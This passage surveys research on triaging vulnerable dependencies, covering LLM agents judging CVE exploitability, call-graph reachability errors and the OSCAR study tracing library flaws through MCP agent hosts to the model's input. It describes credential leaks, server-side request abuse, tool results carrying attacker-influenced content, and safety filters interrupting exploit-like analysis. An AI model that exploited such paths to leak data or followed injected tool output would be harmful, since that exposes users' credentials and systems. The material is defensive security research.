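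Some of the models' errors are debatable. GPT-5.5 often answered that a flaw needed a particular setting when the experts had labelled the code unreachable. The researchers reviewed five such cases and found both explanations valid in four, because the code was unreachable only under the default settings. They still counted these answers as wrong because they had told the models to choose the first reason on the list that applied. GPT-5.5's answer may well have been more useful to a developer.

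Opus 4.6 was more likely to call unreachable code vulnerable, which fits its higher recall and lower precision.

The researchers also scored "uncertain" as a failure, even though the instructions allowed that answer when the evidence was insufficient. A model that guesses may therefore score better on this test and be more dangerous to rely on.

### Newer models on C and C++

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 came out in the first half of 2026. Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *SCARVA*, tested later models, including the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, on programs written in C and C++. They assembled 54 cases in three equal groups:

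- In 18 cases, an attacker can exploit a known flaw in a library through the application. One is nginx, a web server, with a version of OpenSSL that contains Heartbleed, a flaw that lets attackers read a server's memory.
- In 18 cases, the library has a known flaw but an attacker can't exploit it through the application. MongoDB, a database, includes a vulnerable version of the Brotli compression library but doesn't use it for network messages by default.
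- In 18 cases, the library has no known flaw. These act as a control group, which shows whether models invent problems.

Models could answer "affected", "not affected" or "potentially affected". In the main results, the researchers counted "potentially affected" as "affected" because they assumed a cautious team would investigate. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on affected and unaffected applications, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%.

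| Model | Correct: exploitable flaw | Correct: flaw not exploitable | Correct: no known flaw | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | 57.4% | 96.3% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 81.5% | 9.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.5% | 66.0% | 12.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.7% | 88.9% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 with four judges | 79.6% | 100% | 68.5% | 81.9% |

The models scored lowest on the control group, where GPT-5.6 Luna was right less than a tenth of the time. The researchers suggest that developers train these models to find bugs, so they hedge or report a problem when there is none. This matters less for triage than it seems, because a scanner normally wouldn't raise an alert on a library with no known flaw. Without the control group, Luna's average rises to 78% and Opus 5.5's to 71%.

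The first column matters more to a team that wants to clear alerts, because it shows that Opus 5.5 missed almost half of the exploitable flaws. Its predecessor missed about an eighth in VEX-Bench, but the two tests are too different to show that the newer model is worse. C and C++ projects often copy libraries into their own code or choose them at build time, which makes the connections harder to trace.

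Part of the problem was the design of the test, which let agents examine the wrong version of the source code. Barsch and colleagues read 96 of the agents' assessments, including 32 of affected applications. In nine of those 32, the agent examined a newer version in which the developers had already fixed the flaw, and concluded that the application was safe. For example, Gemma 4 examined OpenSSL 4.0 when the case was about version 1.1.1m. A team could reduce this risk by giving the agent only the version the team has installed.

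The researchers also added "judges", models that check the first model's claims against a log of what it did, such as which files it opened. The first model then reads the judges' reports and tries again. This improved the results in 13 of 18 combinations of models and made them worse in five. A panel of four judges helped Qwen 3.8 the most, raising its balanced accuracy from 66.7% to 81.9%. Some of the benefit may come from making the model look again, because the judges on the panel weren't very good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

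Judges can also miss the same errors as the first model. They receive the log but not the source code. In the nine cases where an agent had examined the wrong version, every judge accepted the conclusion, though some noted concerns.

Barsch and colleagues then ran VEX-Bench's simpler method on their own cases. With Qwen 3.8, it reached a balanced accuracy of 69.9%, slightly better than Qwen alone in their system, and used about an eightieth of the text. It correctly cleared nearly all the cases that weren't exploitable but found only 40.7% of the exploitable flaws, so a team that used it to close alerts would have closed most of the alerts about exploitable flaws. One possible reason for the missed flaws is that VEX-Bench doesn't give the agent the library's source code.

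Safety filters can also interrupt the work, because checking whether a flaw is exploitable resembles preparing an attack. The researchers analysed 72 assessments for this and found that OpenAI's filters had flagged seven, all by GPT-5.6 Terra or Sol. Most of those seven ended before the model had finished. The researchers' Anthropic account was in a programme that relaxes such limits for security work, but they had no equivalent approval from OpenAI, which makes the two companies' models harder to compare.

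The agent's written evidence was often weaker than it looked. In 37 of the 96 assessments, the agent treated a lack of evidence as proof, for example by assuming that code it hadn't found didn't exist. The agent judged the application to be affected in 18 assessments. Each of these included a program meant to demonstrate the attack, but only one program ran and triggered the flaw through the application itself.

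## When a tool says a flaw is unreachable and a run shows otherwise

Few teams look at an alert again once a tool has marked the flaw unreachable. When CAPE finds no path to a package, Podder and colleagues call the flaw a false positive and the package "not exploitable", although they keep the alert on their list. But CAPE may find no path only because the call graph is incomplete.

Running the program can show that a tool wrongly marked a function unreachable, because any function that runs is reachable. A function that doesn't run in one test may still run with different input, so any count of errors found this way is a minimum.

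### Two Python programs

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski applied this check to their own tool, SourceLens, in October 2026. SourceLens takes warnings from Semgrep, finds the function that contains each one, and searches for a path to that function in a call graph from Joern, a separate code-analysis tool.

They ran two command-line programs and recorded which functions executed. One was asciinema, which records terminal sessions. They used its integration script, which makes recordings and plays them back, and added scenarios such as uploading to a stand-in server and pausing a recording. The other, Sublist3r, searches for a website's subdomains. It has no integration script, so they followed its instructions and tried its options.

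| | asciinema | Sublist3r |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the program | 134 | 98 |
| Marked unreachable | 123 | 24 |
| Marked unreachable, but ran in the project's own script | 86 | No script |
| Marked unreachable, but ran in at least one scenario | 113 | 19 |

The 86 from the project's own script is the fairer figure for asciinema, because the researchers wrote their extra scenarios after seeing the verdicts and aimed some of them at known warnings. Running that script still contradicted 70% of the verdicts. The Sublist3r count is probably too low, since the program had no network access and never processed a successful search.

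Updating Joern didn't help. The latest release built graphs with fewer links, and it marked exactly the same functions unreachable.

The errors can also be counted as a share of the functions that ran. In asciinema, Joern's graph had no path to 113 of the 124 functions that ran, or 91%. In Sublist3r, it had no path to 19 of 70, or 27%. So although 79% of the "unreachable" verdicts for Sublist3r were wrong, a filter based on them would have dropped only about a quarter of the functions that ran.

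These rates don't apply to Python programs in general, because the researchers started with five projects that already had hand-drawn call graphs and chose two in which the hand-drawn graph and Joern's disagreed. In a third, a face-recognition project, the two graphs agreed on all 23 unreachable functions, but the researchers didn't run it because it needs trained models and datasets.

The test also covers only the programs' own functions, not their dependencies, so it doesn't measure how often a tool wrongly clears a CVE in a library. But any path to a library function has to start in the application's own code. If the call graph is missing a link there, it also misses the library functions reached through that link.

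### Calls that don't look like calls

Many of the missing links were the kinds of call mentioned earlier, which go through a stored function or class, a `with` block or a property. This invented version of the invoice agent's font handling has all three:

```python
1  def main(readers, part):
2      with readers[part]("invoice.pdf") as pages:
3          return pages.fonts
```

Here, `readers` is a table of classes, and line 2 creates an object from the class stored under the name in `part`. A tool has to know the table's contents to identify that class. The `with` block also makes Python run the class's `__enter__` and `__exit__` functions, although neither name appears in the code. On line 3, `pages.fonts` looks like stored data, but if the developer declared `fonts` as a property, Python runs a function to produce it, and that function could call the vulnerable `load_font`.

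Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski recorded the calls between each program's functions and counted those with no link in Joern's graph:

| Kind of call | asciinema | Sublist3r |
|---|---|---|
| Method of an object held in a variable, attribute or parameter | 18 | 0 |
| Start or end of a `with` block | 16 | 0 |
| Property read | 13 | 0 |
| Class passed as a value | 7 | 11 |
| Creating an object from a named class | 7 | 2 |
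| Resuming a generator, a function that pauses between results | 7 | 0 |
| Call that passes through library code | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 73 | 17 |

Some of the gaps are specific to Joern. It linked all seven observed calls that create an object from a class with a capitalised name, but missed nine of the 11 for classes with lower-case names. Python programmers usually capitalise class names, and Joern seems to rely on that convention. The researchers inferred this from the graphs and didn't check Joern's code.

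### Four links and fifty functions

A few missing links in a tool's graph can make it wrongly mark many functions as unreachable. In asciinema, each command a user can type, such as play or record, has its own class. The program stores the chosen command's class in a variable, creates an object from it and runs the object's `execute` function. Joern's graph had no links for these steps. When the researchers added three of the missing links, restoring the path for playing and recording, 27 of the 113 functions wrongly marked unreachable became reachable.

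A fourth link added another 23 functions. It leads to the function that does the recording, which asciinema passes as the default value of a parameter. Four links therefore account for 50 of the 113 errors. The rest are harder to fix, because reaching all 113 functions takes 50 links, most of which add only one function.

Sublist3r has a similar weak point. Its main function builds a list of classes, one for each search engine, and creates an object from each. One link to one of those classes makes 11 of the 19 functions reachable, and seven links make all 19 reachable.

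The researchers also tried adding the missing links for one type of call at a time in asciinema. Adding links for calls that depend on a value, such as a stored class, recovered 67 of the 113 functions. Adding links for calls that Python makes implicitly, such as property reads, recovered only 10. Adding both types recovered 101, because many functions could be reached only with links of both types.

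The error rate therefore depends heavily on where the first gap in the graph is. A gap near the start of a program cuts off most of it, while one in a rarely used part cuts off only one or two functions. An agent host that looks up each tool by the name the model requests has the same structure as asciinema's command handling. If the graph breaks at that lookup, every tool and every library behind it will look unreachable.

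### What an "unknown" verdict recovers

SourceLens changes an "unreachable" verdict to "unknown" if it finds any of five warning signs:

- The function's name starts with an underscore, which developers use for private functions and for those that Python calls implicitly.
- The target is a class with no reachable methods, or its name contains a word such as "plugin" that suggests a framework calls it.
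- The target has no links at all.
- The file that contains it has few links.
- The whole graph has almost none.

The rule changed 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema to "unknown", and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r. Without the underscore as a sign, it would have changed only 14 in asciinema and none in Sublist3r.

The rule missed the errors that matter most for security. Semgrep had raised six security warnings in the two programs, and Joern's graph had no path to five of them, all in asciinema. All five flagged functions ran, two of them in the project's own script, yet the rule left every one as "unreachable". One was the recording function, which Semgrep had flagged because it starts other programs. The rule examines only the target and its file, and these functions have ordinary names and plenty of links nearby. The gap was several calls earlier, so the rule couldn't detect it.

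It is also unclear whether the rule separates wrong verdicts from right ones. The runs contradicted all but 15 of the "unreachable" verdicts in the two programs, and the rule changed five of those 15 to "unknown" too. When the researchers treated every public function as an entry point, as analysts of libraries do, the rule changed every "unreachable" verdict to "unknown", so a team could not have used it to find the wrong ones.

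Someone still has to check the flaws a tool can't classify, and some of them are reachable. In a test on 13 modules of Java projects, Semgrep left 135 CVEs "undetermined" because it had no pattern for recognising the vulnerable code. *FIKA*, which builds its own call graph, found a path from the project's code to the vulnerable code for 31 of them, or 23%.

### Earlier checks against running programs

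Researchers had seen the same problem in Java years before. SAP's scanner, first called Vulas and later Eclipse Steady, searches a call graph for vulnerable functions and records which functions run during tests. It then uses every function that ran as an extra starting point for the search. *Beyond Metadata* (Ponta, Plate and Sabetta, 2018) reports 390 cases across 496 SAP applications in which an application could reach a known flaw. Of these, 32 (about 8%) turned up only when the two methods were combined. The call graph alone would have missed at least that share, since some of the other cases may have come only from the tests. According to Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, the SAP team later put the figure at 11.7%.

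One cause was reflection, which Java has as well as Go. Another was frameworks that call the application instead of being called by it. Ponta and colleagues show this with a file-upload application to which they had added outdated libraries. It used a version of the Struts web framework with the flaw that attackers exploited in the 2017 Equifax breach. A search that starts from the application's own code can't reach the parts of Struts that call it. But when the researchers tested the running application, one of the functions involved in the flaw ran.

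In *A comparative study of vulnerability reporting by software composition analysis tools*, Imtiaz, Thorn and Williams (2021) ran Steady on OpenMRS, a medical records system made up of 44 projects. Steady raised 2,489 alerts on the Java code. Its call graph had a path to the vulnerable code for 54 of them, and unit tests ran the vulnerable code for 41, but only 13 alerts were in both groups. The call graph had no path for the other 28 alerts whose vulnerable code ran, and for 11 of those it didn't show the application using the package at all.

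The tests missed even more because they ran only about 20% of the code. The alerts also repeat across projects, so the 41 may represent far fewer distinct flaws. This makes 28 out of 41 an unreliable estimate of Steady's error rate, but it is a clear sign that the two methods miss different flaws.

### How many calls Python tools find

Most research on Python call graphs measures recall, the share of real calls that a tool's graph contains. Published figures range from about 50% to nearly 90%, and much of the difference comes from how studies define a real call.

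*PyCG* (2021) compares call graphs, which show which functions call which, from a tool of the same name with graphs that a researcher drew by hand, taking about ten hours per project. Across five projects, the tool found an average of 69.9% of the calls in the hand-drawn graphs, with 68% for asciinema and 61.6% for Sublist3r. Almost all the calls it reported were correct.

The hand-drawn graphs also had gaps. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski used the same graphs. In asciinema, 66 functions were unreachable in both the hand-drawn graph and Joern's, but 57 of them ran when the program was executed. Many of the missing links were property reads and `with` blocks, which the person who drew the graph may not have regarded as calls. A tool that misses the same calls as the hand-drawn graph it is compared with will look more accurate than it is.

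*DyPyBench* (Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel, 2024) compared PyCG's call graphs with the calls recorded while running the test suites of 39 Python projects. The graphs contained 49% of the recorded calls. That figure probably exaggerates the problem for security work, because 59% of the functions missing from the graphs belonged to Python's built-in types, such as the one that trims spaces from text, and missing a call like that rarely hides anything else. About 12% more of the missing functions were in the graphs under a different name.

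By contrast, *NoCFG* (2021) reports 89% recall for its own tool on five projects. The researchers used the projects' tests as the starting points for both the call graph and the recorded runs, which probably made the two more likely to match.

Language models can also find calls by reading the code. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, gave ten models short programs and recorded which calls happened when the programs ran. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 85.3% of the calls in Python, and 73.7% of the calls it listed had happened. Some of the others were on branches that the test input didn't take. A reachability tool should include those, so 73.7% understates the model's precision for this purpose. But real applications are much harder to analyze than the Python programs in this test, which averaged only 41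 lines, and the prompt told the models which functions made calls.

These figures don't measure the share of flaws that a tool would wrongly mark as unreachable, because losing 30% of the links could hide almost nothing or, as in asciinema, almost everything.

### An illustration of what a filter costs

Suppose a team has 1,000 alerts, 50 of them exploitable. It uses a reachability filter that removes 62% of the other 950, about the reduction Zhou and colleagues reported for their function-level check. The filter also wrongly clears 10% of the exploitable flaws. The last column repeats the calculation for a filter that wrongly clears 40%. Apart from the 62%, the numbers in this example are invented.

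| | No filter | Filter wrongly clears 10% | Filter wrongly clears 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts left in the queue | 1,000 | 406 | 391 |
| Exploitable flaws in the queue | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Precision of the queue | 5% | 11.1% | 7.7% |
| Alerts cleared | 0 | 594 | 609 |
| Exploitable flaws cleared | 0 | 5 | 20 |

With the 10% filter, the team has 594 fewer alerts to read, and the share worth reading more than doubles, although nearly nine in ten of the remaining alerts are still false alarms by the exploitability test. The filter also removes five exploitable flaws, so nobody will look at them.

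The filter that wrongly clears 40% of the exploitable flaws loses 20 of them. A team that watches only its queue may well still be satisfied, because the queue is 15 alerts shorter than with the better filter and precision is higher than before filtering. A filter that wrongly cleared 62% of the exploitable flaws would produce the shortest queue of the three, but its precision would be exactly 5%, the same as if the team had deleted 62% of all alerts at random.

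The number to measure is therefore the share of exploitable flaws that the filter wrongly marks as unreachable. Vendors more often advertise the share of alerts removed, which goes up when the filter makes this mistake.

Both 10% and 40% are plausible. ConVReach wrongly cleared two of 61 reachable flaws, and OSV-Scanner's reachability mode wrongly cleared one of seven. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite an npm tool, SōjiTantei, that missed 47.6% of what a manual check had found. These studies define a real flaw differently, and most are small.

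Zhou and colleagues' filter kept all nine of their confirmed alerts, but nine is too few to show that it rarely clears real flaws. A filter that wrongly clears 10% of real flaws would keep all nine about 39% of the time, and one that wrongly clears 25% would do so about 8% of the time.

A team can estimate how often its filter wrongly marks exploitable flaws as unreachable by running it on flaws already known to be exploitable. If the filter wrongly clears 40% of such flaws, it would almost certainly clear at least one in a test of twenty. But twenty flaws are too few to confirm that a filter is good, since one that wrongly clears 14% would still clear none of them about one time in 20.

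Teams can also review a random sample of the cleared alerts. In the illustration, a sample of 100 would include at least one of the 20 flaws lost with the 40% filter about 97% of the time, but at least one of the five lost with the 10% filter only about 60% of the time. The review would take 50 hours at the half hour per case that VEX-Bench's annotators needed.

Recording which functions run during the team's existing tests takes much less work. If a function that the tool marked unreachable runs, the tool was wrong, and a few errors caused by the same missing link can point to a whole group of wrong verdicts. How many errors this catches depends on how much of the code the tests run. In the eight Java projects that *FIKA* covers, the tests ran 54% of the places where the code calls a library, and only 18% in the lowest project.

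*FIKA* uses a language model to write code that reaches the remaining places, and it succeeded for 609 of 1,465. It also showed that 43 of 44 flagged CVEs involved library functions that the projects could run. But it tests a flaw only if its call graph already has a path to it, so it can confirm alerts but can't find reachable flaws that the graph wrongly marks as unreachable. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes a system that can add calls recorded in real runs to the graph. That would fill a gap like the one in asciinema's command handling, if someone runs the command.

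## What vulnerable libraries do inside a running agent

A test run can prove that an agent reaches a vulnerable function, but the function may do no harm because its input is harmless or a later check stops the damage. To learn what a flaw does, someone has to trigger it in a working agent and look at the results.

*Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces the effects of known flaws in running agents with a new tool, OSCAR (Open-Source CVE Analysis for Agent Runtime). Given a known flaw, a task for the agent and an input, OSCAR determines whether the flaw had an actual effect in that run and how far the effect travelled towards the language model.

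### Running the same task twice

OSCAR runs the task once with the vulnerable version of the package and once with the fixed version. The tool input, host settings and outside services stay the same, so any difference between the runs should come from the package.

Some of those differences have nothing to do with the flaw. A new release often contains unrelated changes, and one early difference can cause many later ones. OSCAR therefore uses the CVE entry, security advisories and the patch to work out which conditions trigger the flaw and which behaviour the fix prevents. It keeps only the differences that match both and treats the earliest as the start of the effect. If none match, it reports no effect.

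To follow an effect through the agent, OSCAR records each run as a graph with five layers:

- The program layer holds the functions and statements that ran and the values they handled.
- The resource layer holds the files and other outside resources that the program read or changed.
- The MCP layer holds the tool request, its parameters, its result and the message that carries the result.
- The host layer holds whatever the agent host does to the result before the model sees it.
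- The agent layer holds the text that the model reads and the action that the agent takes next.

A call graph shows what a program could do, while this graph contains only what happened in one run.

### Following one file through the agent

Ji and colleagues illustrate the method with an MCP tool that should read files from only one permitted folder. The vulnerable version doesn't check that a requested file is inside that folder, a flaw called path traversal. The researchers put a test file containing a unique marker in a different folder and had the agent ask for it.

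1. The agent calls the tool, and the location of the test file arrives as a parameter.
2. The vulnerable version opens the file and reads the marker. The fixed version rejects the request before it opens anything.
3. The vulnerable tool puts the marker in its result, and an MCP message carries the result to the host.
4. The host processes the result and adds it to the model's next input, where the marker is still recognisable.

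The file read happens only in the vulnerable run, it fits the conditions that trigger the flaw, and the patch blocks it. OSCAR therefore identifies the read as the start of the effect, with the file as the affected object and the marker as the consequence.

OSCAR then assigns the effect one of three boundaries, depending on how far it got. Here it is Observation, because the marker is in the text the model reads. It would have been Tool if the marker had entered the tool's result but the host had removed it, and Runtime if the marker had never entered the result.

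An effect still counts if it changes form on the way to the model. For example, if the host reformatted the contents of a file that the tool should never have opened, the model would still be reading them. An error message about the file wouldn't count, because it doesn't include the contents.

### Where 51 effects stopped

The three boundaries come from a preliminary manual study. The researchers matched MCP servers, agent tools and their dependencies with known flaws, which gave them 52 cases from 49 open-source projects. For each case, they built an input and an environment that met the conditions for the flaw, ran the whole agent task and recorded what happened. Three researchers read the records independently, settled their disagreements and then reviewed all the cases again using common rules.

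The flaw had a realised effect in 51 of the 52 cases.

| Furthest point | Effects | What stopped them there |
|---|---|---|
| The text that the model reads | 32 (62.7%) | Nothing |
| The tool's result | 15 (29.4%) | The host removed or replaced text (9), or lost the content when it converted an image or other non-text item (6) |
| The program and its surroundings | 4 (7.8%) | The tool left the effect out of its result |

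The flaws most often exposed information, in 32 cases. They gave access to a resource the program shouldn't have used in 28 cases, broke a rule about permissions or routing in 18, and changed something outside the program in 15. Many cases involved more than one of these harms.

Only the nine removals look like protection, and they depend on the host. In a host that doesn't remove such text, the same library could expose its contents to the model. The six conversions are even less dependable as a safeguard, because the content disappeared as a side effect of changing its format. *Tools* (2025), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, allows a result to contain text, images, audio, links or embedded files, so a host that handled more of these formats might let more effects through.

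The specification also requires servers to sanitise tool outputs and recommends that clients, the part of the host that talks to MCP servers, validate results before passing them to the model. But validation may not catch the contents of a file that the tool shouldn't have read, because they can look exactly like those of a permitted file.

### Four methods on 50 cases

Ji and colleagues then tested OSCAR on 50 new cases from different projects. They built a task for each case with DeepSeek Harness, an agent host, and checked by hand whether the flaw had an effect, which it did in 28 cases. They also ran three other methods on the same cases.

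| Method | Real effects found (of 28) | Harmless cases flagged (of 22) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reachability | 28 | 16 | 68% |
| AgentFuzz | 23 | 1 | 88% |
| MCP-BiFlow | 18 | 3 | 74% |
| OSCAR | 27 | 1 | 96% |

Code reachability found every real effect, but it flagged 44 of the 50 cases, and 16 of those were false alarms. In nine of the false alarms, the run reached the vulnerable code but the input didn't meet the conditions for the flaw. In the other seven, some of the behaviour connected with the flaw occurred but didn't change a file, a value or anything else that mattered.

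Those nine cases are false alarms only if judged by whether the flaw actually took effect. A different input might well have triggered it, so a security team would probably want to see these alerts.

The perfect score for finding real effects is also less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers had already confirmed that each flawed component was on the path the tool runs. And the reachability check started from the tool itself, so it skipped the host's lookup of tools by name, where a gap in the call graph can do the most harm.

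AgentFuzz, by contrast, is designed to find unknown flaws in agents (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, 2025). It writes prompts in ordinary language and rewrites them until the agent gets close to a sensitive operation, such as running code. It then inserts a harmless test payload and checks whether the payload reaches the operation. In 20 popular open-source agents, it examined 828 places where the code performs such an operation and found 34 exploitable flaws in 14 of the agents. Static analysis, which reads code without running it, had missed 24 of them.

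That design helps explain why AgentFuzz missed five effects in Ji and colleagues' test. In each case, the flaw changed a file or other stored state without consistently producing an error, a crash or any other signal that AgentFuzz looks for.

*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes MCP-BiFlow, which analyzes the code of MCP servers. It traces data from a request into a sensitive operation, and from an outside source into an MCP tool's result. On its own benchmark, MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known flaws in MCP servers, while the best of four other tools found 11. Hou and colleagues also ran it on 15,452 server repositories, where it flagged 549 groups of suspected flaws. Manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers.

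In Ji and colleagues' test, MCP-BiFlow found all 18 effects that entered a tool's result and none of the 10 that didn't. If a flaw only changes a file, the effect doesn't appear in the returned data, so the part of the analysis that follows that data can't detect it.

OSCAR made two mistakes. It missed a real effect because it couldn't link a change in an outside resource to the tool call that caused it, and it reported an effect where only an intermediate step had occurred. Removing the information about the patch raised the number of mistakes to nine, and removing the run of the fixed version raised it to seven.

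OSCAR also had some advantages, because its developers defined what a realised effect is, chose the cases and labelled them, while the other three methods measure somewhat different things. The gap between OSCAR and AgentFuzz is only four cases out of 50. The results are good evidence that a paired run can separate real effects from mere execution, but weaker evidence of how well OSCAR would do on cases its developers had not chosen.

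Finding how far an effect travels was harder. OSCAR identified the correct boundary for 24 of the 28 effects, was off by one step for three, and gave no answer for one. In one of the three errors, it misclassified diagnostic information in a tool's result as the effect itself.

OSCAR did much worse when the researchers replaced its graph with an ordered log of the same events, correctly placing only 16 of the 28 effects. The other 12 had stopped earlier, but the log version counted them as reaching the model because related differences also showed up there. A team that searches its agent's logs for suspicious text could make the same mistake.

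### Known flaws in five agent hosts

Ji and colleagues also tried OSCAR on ARIS, an open-source system that coordinates agents to review literature, run machine-learning experiments and write papers. Yang, Li and Li (2026) describe it in *ARIS* as more than 65 skills, written as plain-text instructions with no dependencies of their own. The packages that Ji and colleagues scanned therefore belong to the agent hosts that run ARIS, so the results describe those hosts more than ARIS.

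Yang and colleagues tested ARIS with Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. Ji and colleagues ran it with five other hosts: DeepSeek Harness, Qwen-Agent, PraisonAI, Goose and OpenCode. Their scanner checked 5,941 dependency entries and found 117 vulnerable package versions, with 303 different CVEs among them. A reachability check left 25 cases in which the host's normal functions could use the vulnerable code, counting a flaw once for each host.

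For each of the 25, the researchers wrote a task based on the host's documentation and ran the vulnerable and fixed versions three times each. OSCAR found a realised effect in nine cases, and the researchers confirmed all nine from the full records. In the other 16, OSCAR either found no effect or didn't have enough evidence to decide, and the paper doesn't report how many fell into each group.

The nine effects come from five flaws:

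| Flawed package | Hosts | What happened | Reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| mobile-mcp, for controlling phones | DeepSeek Harness, Qwen-Agent, PraisonAI | The tool saved a screenshot outside the intended folder | No |
| Requests, for web requests | Qwen-Agent, PraisonAI, OpenCode | A stored login ended up in the model's input | Yes |
| FastMCP, for building MCP servers | Goose | The tool returned an administrator's data without permission | Yes |
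| GitPython, for version control | OpenCode | The tool wrote an invalid path, which another tool later returned | Yes |
| Mammoth, for converting documents | Goose | The conversion changed a file outside the permitted area | No |

Five flaws out of 303 is about 1.7%, but this is a minimum. The reachability check may have wrongly cleared some of the others, and each of the 25 remaining cases got only one constructed task.

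Severity scores were a poor guide to which flaws reached the model. The Requests flaw accounts for three of the five effects that reached it, but OSV's *GHSA-9hjg-9r4m-mvj7* (2025) gives the flaw a CVSS score of only 5.3. The mobile-mcp flaw scores 8.1 in OSV's *CVE-2026-33989* but never reached the model in any of the three hosts. This doesn't make the scores wrong, since CVSS doesn't measure how far an effect travels in an agent. But a team that looked only at flaws scoring 7 or more would have skipped the Requests flaw, which exposed a login to the model.

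In the OpenCode test of the Requests flaw, the agent had the ordinary task of retrieving and summarising the latest incident from ServiceNow, which companies use to track IT problems. The researchers had stored a login in a .netrc file and set up their own web server. Requests 2.32.3 picked the wrong login and sent it to that server. The login then appeared in the tool's result, OpenCode saved the result in its session history, and the next request to the model included the login. None of this happened with Requests 2.32.4.

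The paper doesn't explain how the login got from the outgoing request into the tool's result. The test server may have sent it back, which a real attacker would have little reason to do. If so, the theft is realistic, but the login may be less likely to appear in the model's input during a real attack.

The Mammoth result is also hard to interpret. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11849* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that lets an attacker read files by having their contents copied into the converted document. Ji and colleagues record a changed file but no sign of the effect in the tool's result. Both could be true if the tool saved the converted document to disk without returning its text, but their paper doesn't discuss the difference.

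### Effects that reach the model

The host passes each tool result back to the model, so anything a flawed library adds to a result can influence the next tool call.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-32871* (2026) describes a flaw in FastMCP that lets an attacker use the server's own credentials to send requests to parts of a system that the tool should never contact. If the invoice agent's order lookup had a similar flaw, it might return another customer's order along with the right one. The model can't reliably detect that the second order is unauthorized, so it could quote that order in an answer or pass the details to a tool that sends email.

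The returned text can also come from an attacker. Hou and colleagues cite CVE-2025-53355, in which a server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs containers, returned a program's log to the agent. The log's contents could influence a later tool call. In eight of the 32 known flaws in their benchmark, returned content contributes to a later harmful operation.

Ji and colleagues' results don't show how often this happens. OSCAR records the agent's next action, but its scale only goes as far as the text the model reads, and the paper doesn't count how many of the 32 effects changed what the agent did. Tests of OpenClaw's old prompt-injection flaws showed that models also ignore many planted instructions. Stolen data is a different problem because a model may repeat it while doing exactly what the user asked.

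The MCP specification recommends that hosts show users a tool's inputs before calling it, partly to avoid leaking data. A user could then spot a login about to be sent in an email, but wouldn't have seen the Requests leak, because the library added the login after the tool had received its inputs.

### Effects that the model never sees

A flaw can do damage even if its effects don't spread further through the agent. In the Qwen-Agent test, the task was to take a screenshot and save it to a location set in the job's configuration, which was outside the permitted folder. Mobile-mcp 0.0.48 saved the file there, while version 0.0.49 refused. The researchers confirmed this by inspecting the disk, since the tool's result showed no sign of the problem.

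Neither the model nor a person reading the conversation would have noticed anything wrong. The glyphset flaw in the invoice agent would probably go unnoticed too, because a crafted font would write a file somewhere on the machine while pagereader returned the invoice's text as usual. Monitoring only the agent's conversation would miss this, so a team also has to watch files, network connections and other changes outside the conversation.

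The same applies when the host removes sensitive text before the model sees it. By then, the tool has already read the file or used the credentials. If the host logs the result before cleaning it, the text may also remain in the log, where other people or programs can find it.

Some changes made through a library flaw can reach the model later. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-44243* (2026) describes how the GitPython flaw lets an attacker write, move or delete files outside the folder where a repository keeps its internal data. In the OpenCode test, one step wrote an invalid path and a different tool returned it afterwards. OSCAR caught this because both steps were part of the same task, but it stops tracing when the task ends. ARIS keeps a research wiki of papers, ideas and results that agents consult in later sessions. If a flaw altered a page of the wiki, the change could enter the model's input days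 after a trace had recorded it as a Runtime effect.

### What the constructed inputs leave open

Ji and colleagues chose flaws in software that agents use and built the inputs and environments to meet the conditions for each, so their result of 51 out of 52 doesn't mean that a vulnerable library has a 98% chance of harming an agent. They had no records of ordinary agent use, and they state that their results don't show how often flaws are triggered in practice. The same limitation applies to the 32 effects that reached the model. These are 63% of a chosen set, so the share that reaches the model in real use could be much higher or lower.

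Even when such a test produces the effect, the flaw may not be exploitable. In the screenshot test, the unsafe location came from the job's configuration. If only the owner can edit that configuration, an outsider would need another way to supply the location, such as persuading the model to choose it. The Requests test needed a stored login as well as a crafted web address. A team that reproduced one of these results would still have to work out who can supply the input in its own deployment.

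The missing data on how often requests trigger a flaw matter more for accidents than for attacks. If one request in a million met a flaw's conditions, an agent handling 1,000 requests a day would trigger it by chance about once in three years. An attacker who knows the conditions and can reach the input needs only one request. A constructed input is therefore a reasonable imitation of an attack, as long as an attacker could send it.

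OSCAR's "no effect" result means only that it couldn't establish an effect for that task and input, and Ji and colleagues warn against treating the flaw as harmless in general. Even in the ARIS cases, where the researchers wrote tasks to exercise the vulnerable functions, OSCAR couldn't confirm an effect for 16 of 25 reachable flaws. Some of those may be harmless in these hosts, while others may need a different input.

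Paired runs also require someone to build a task, an input and an environment for each flaw, which isn't practical for hundreds of alerts. They need a fixed version of the package too, and installing that version is often easier than building the test. Paired runs are most useful when a team can't update or needs to know what a flaw may already have done.

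## How teams work through the alerts

Nobody can build a test run for every alert, so most teams sort alerts with a cheaper routine and save detailed checks for the few that seem to matter. The routine usually has five steps:

1. Merge duplicates. Netcall appears twice in the invoice agent's tree, but there is only one copy to update.
2. Filter out alerts that fail an early test, such as those on packages the application never loads.
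3. Rank the rest.
4. Assign each alert to someone who can change the software. Alerts on the order-lookup server go to the team that runs it, not to the invoice agent's developer.
5. Patch, mitigate or accept.

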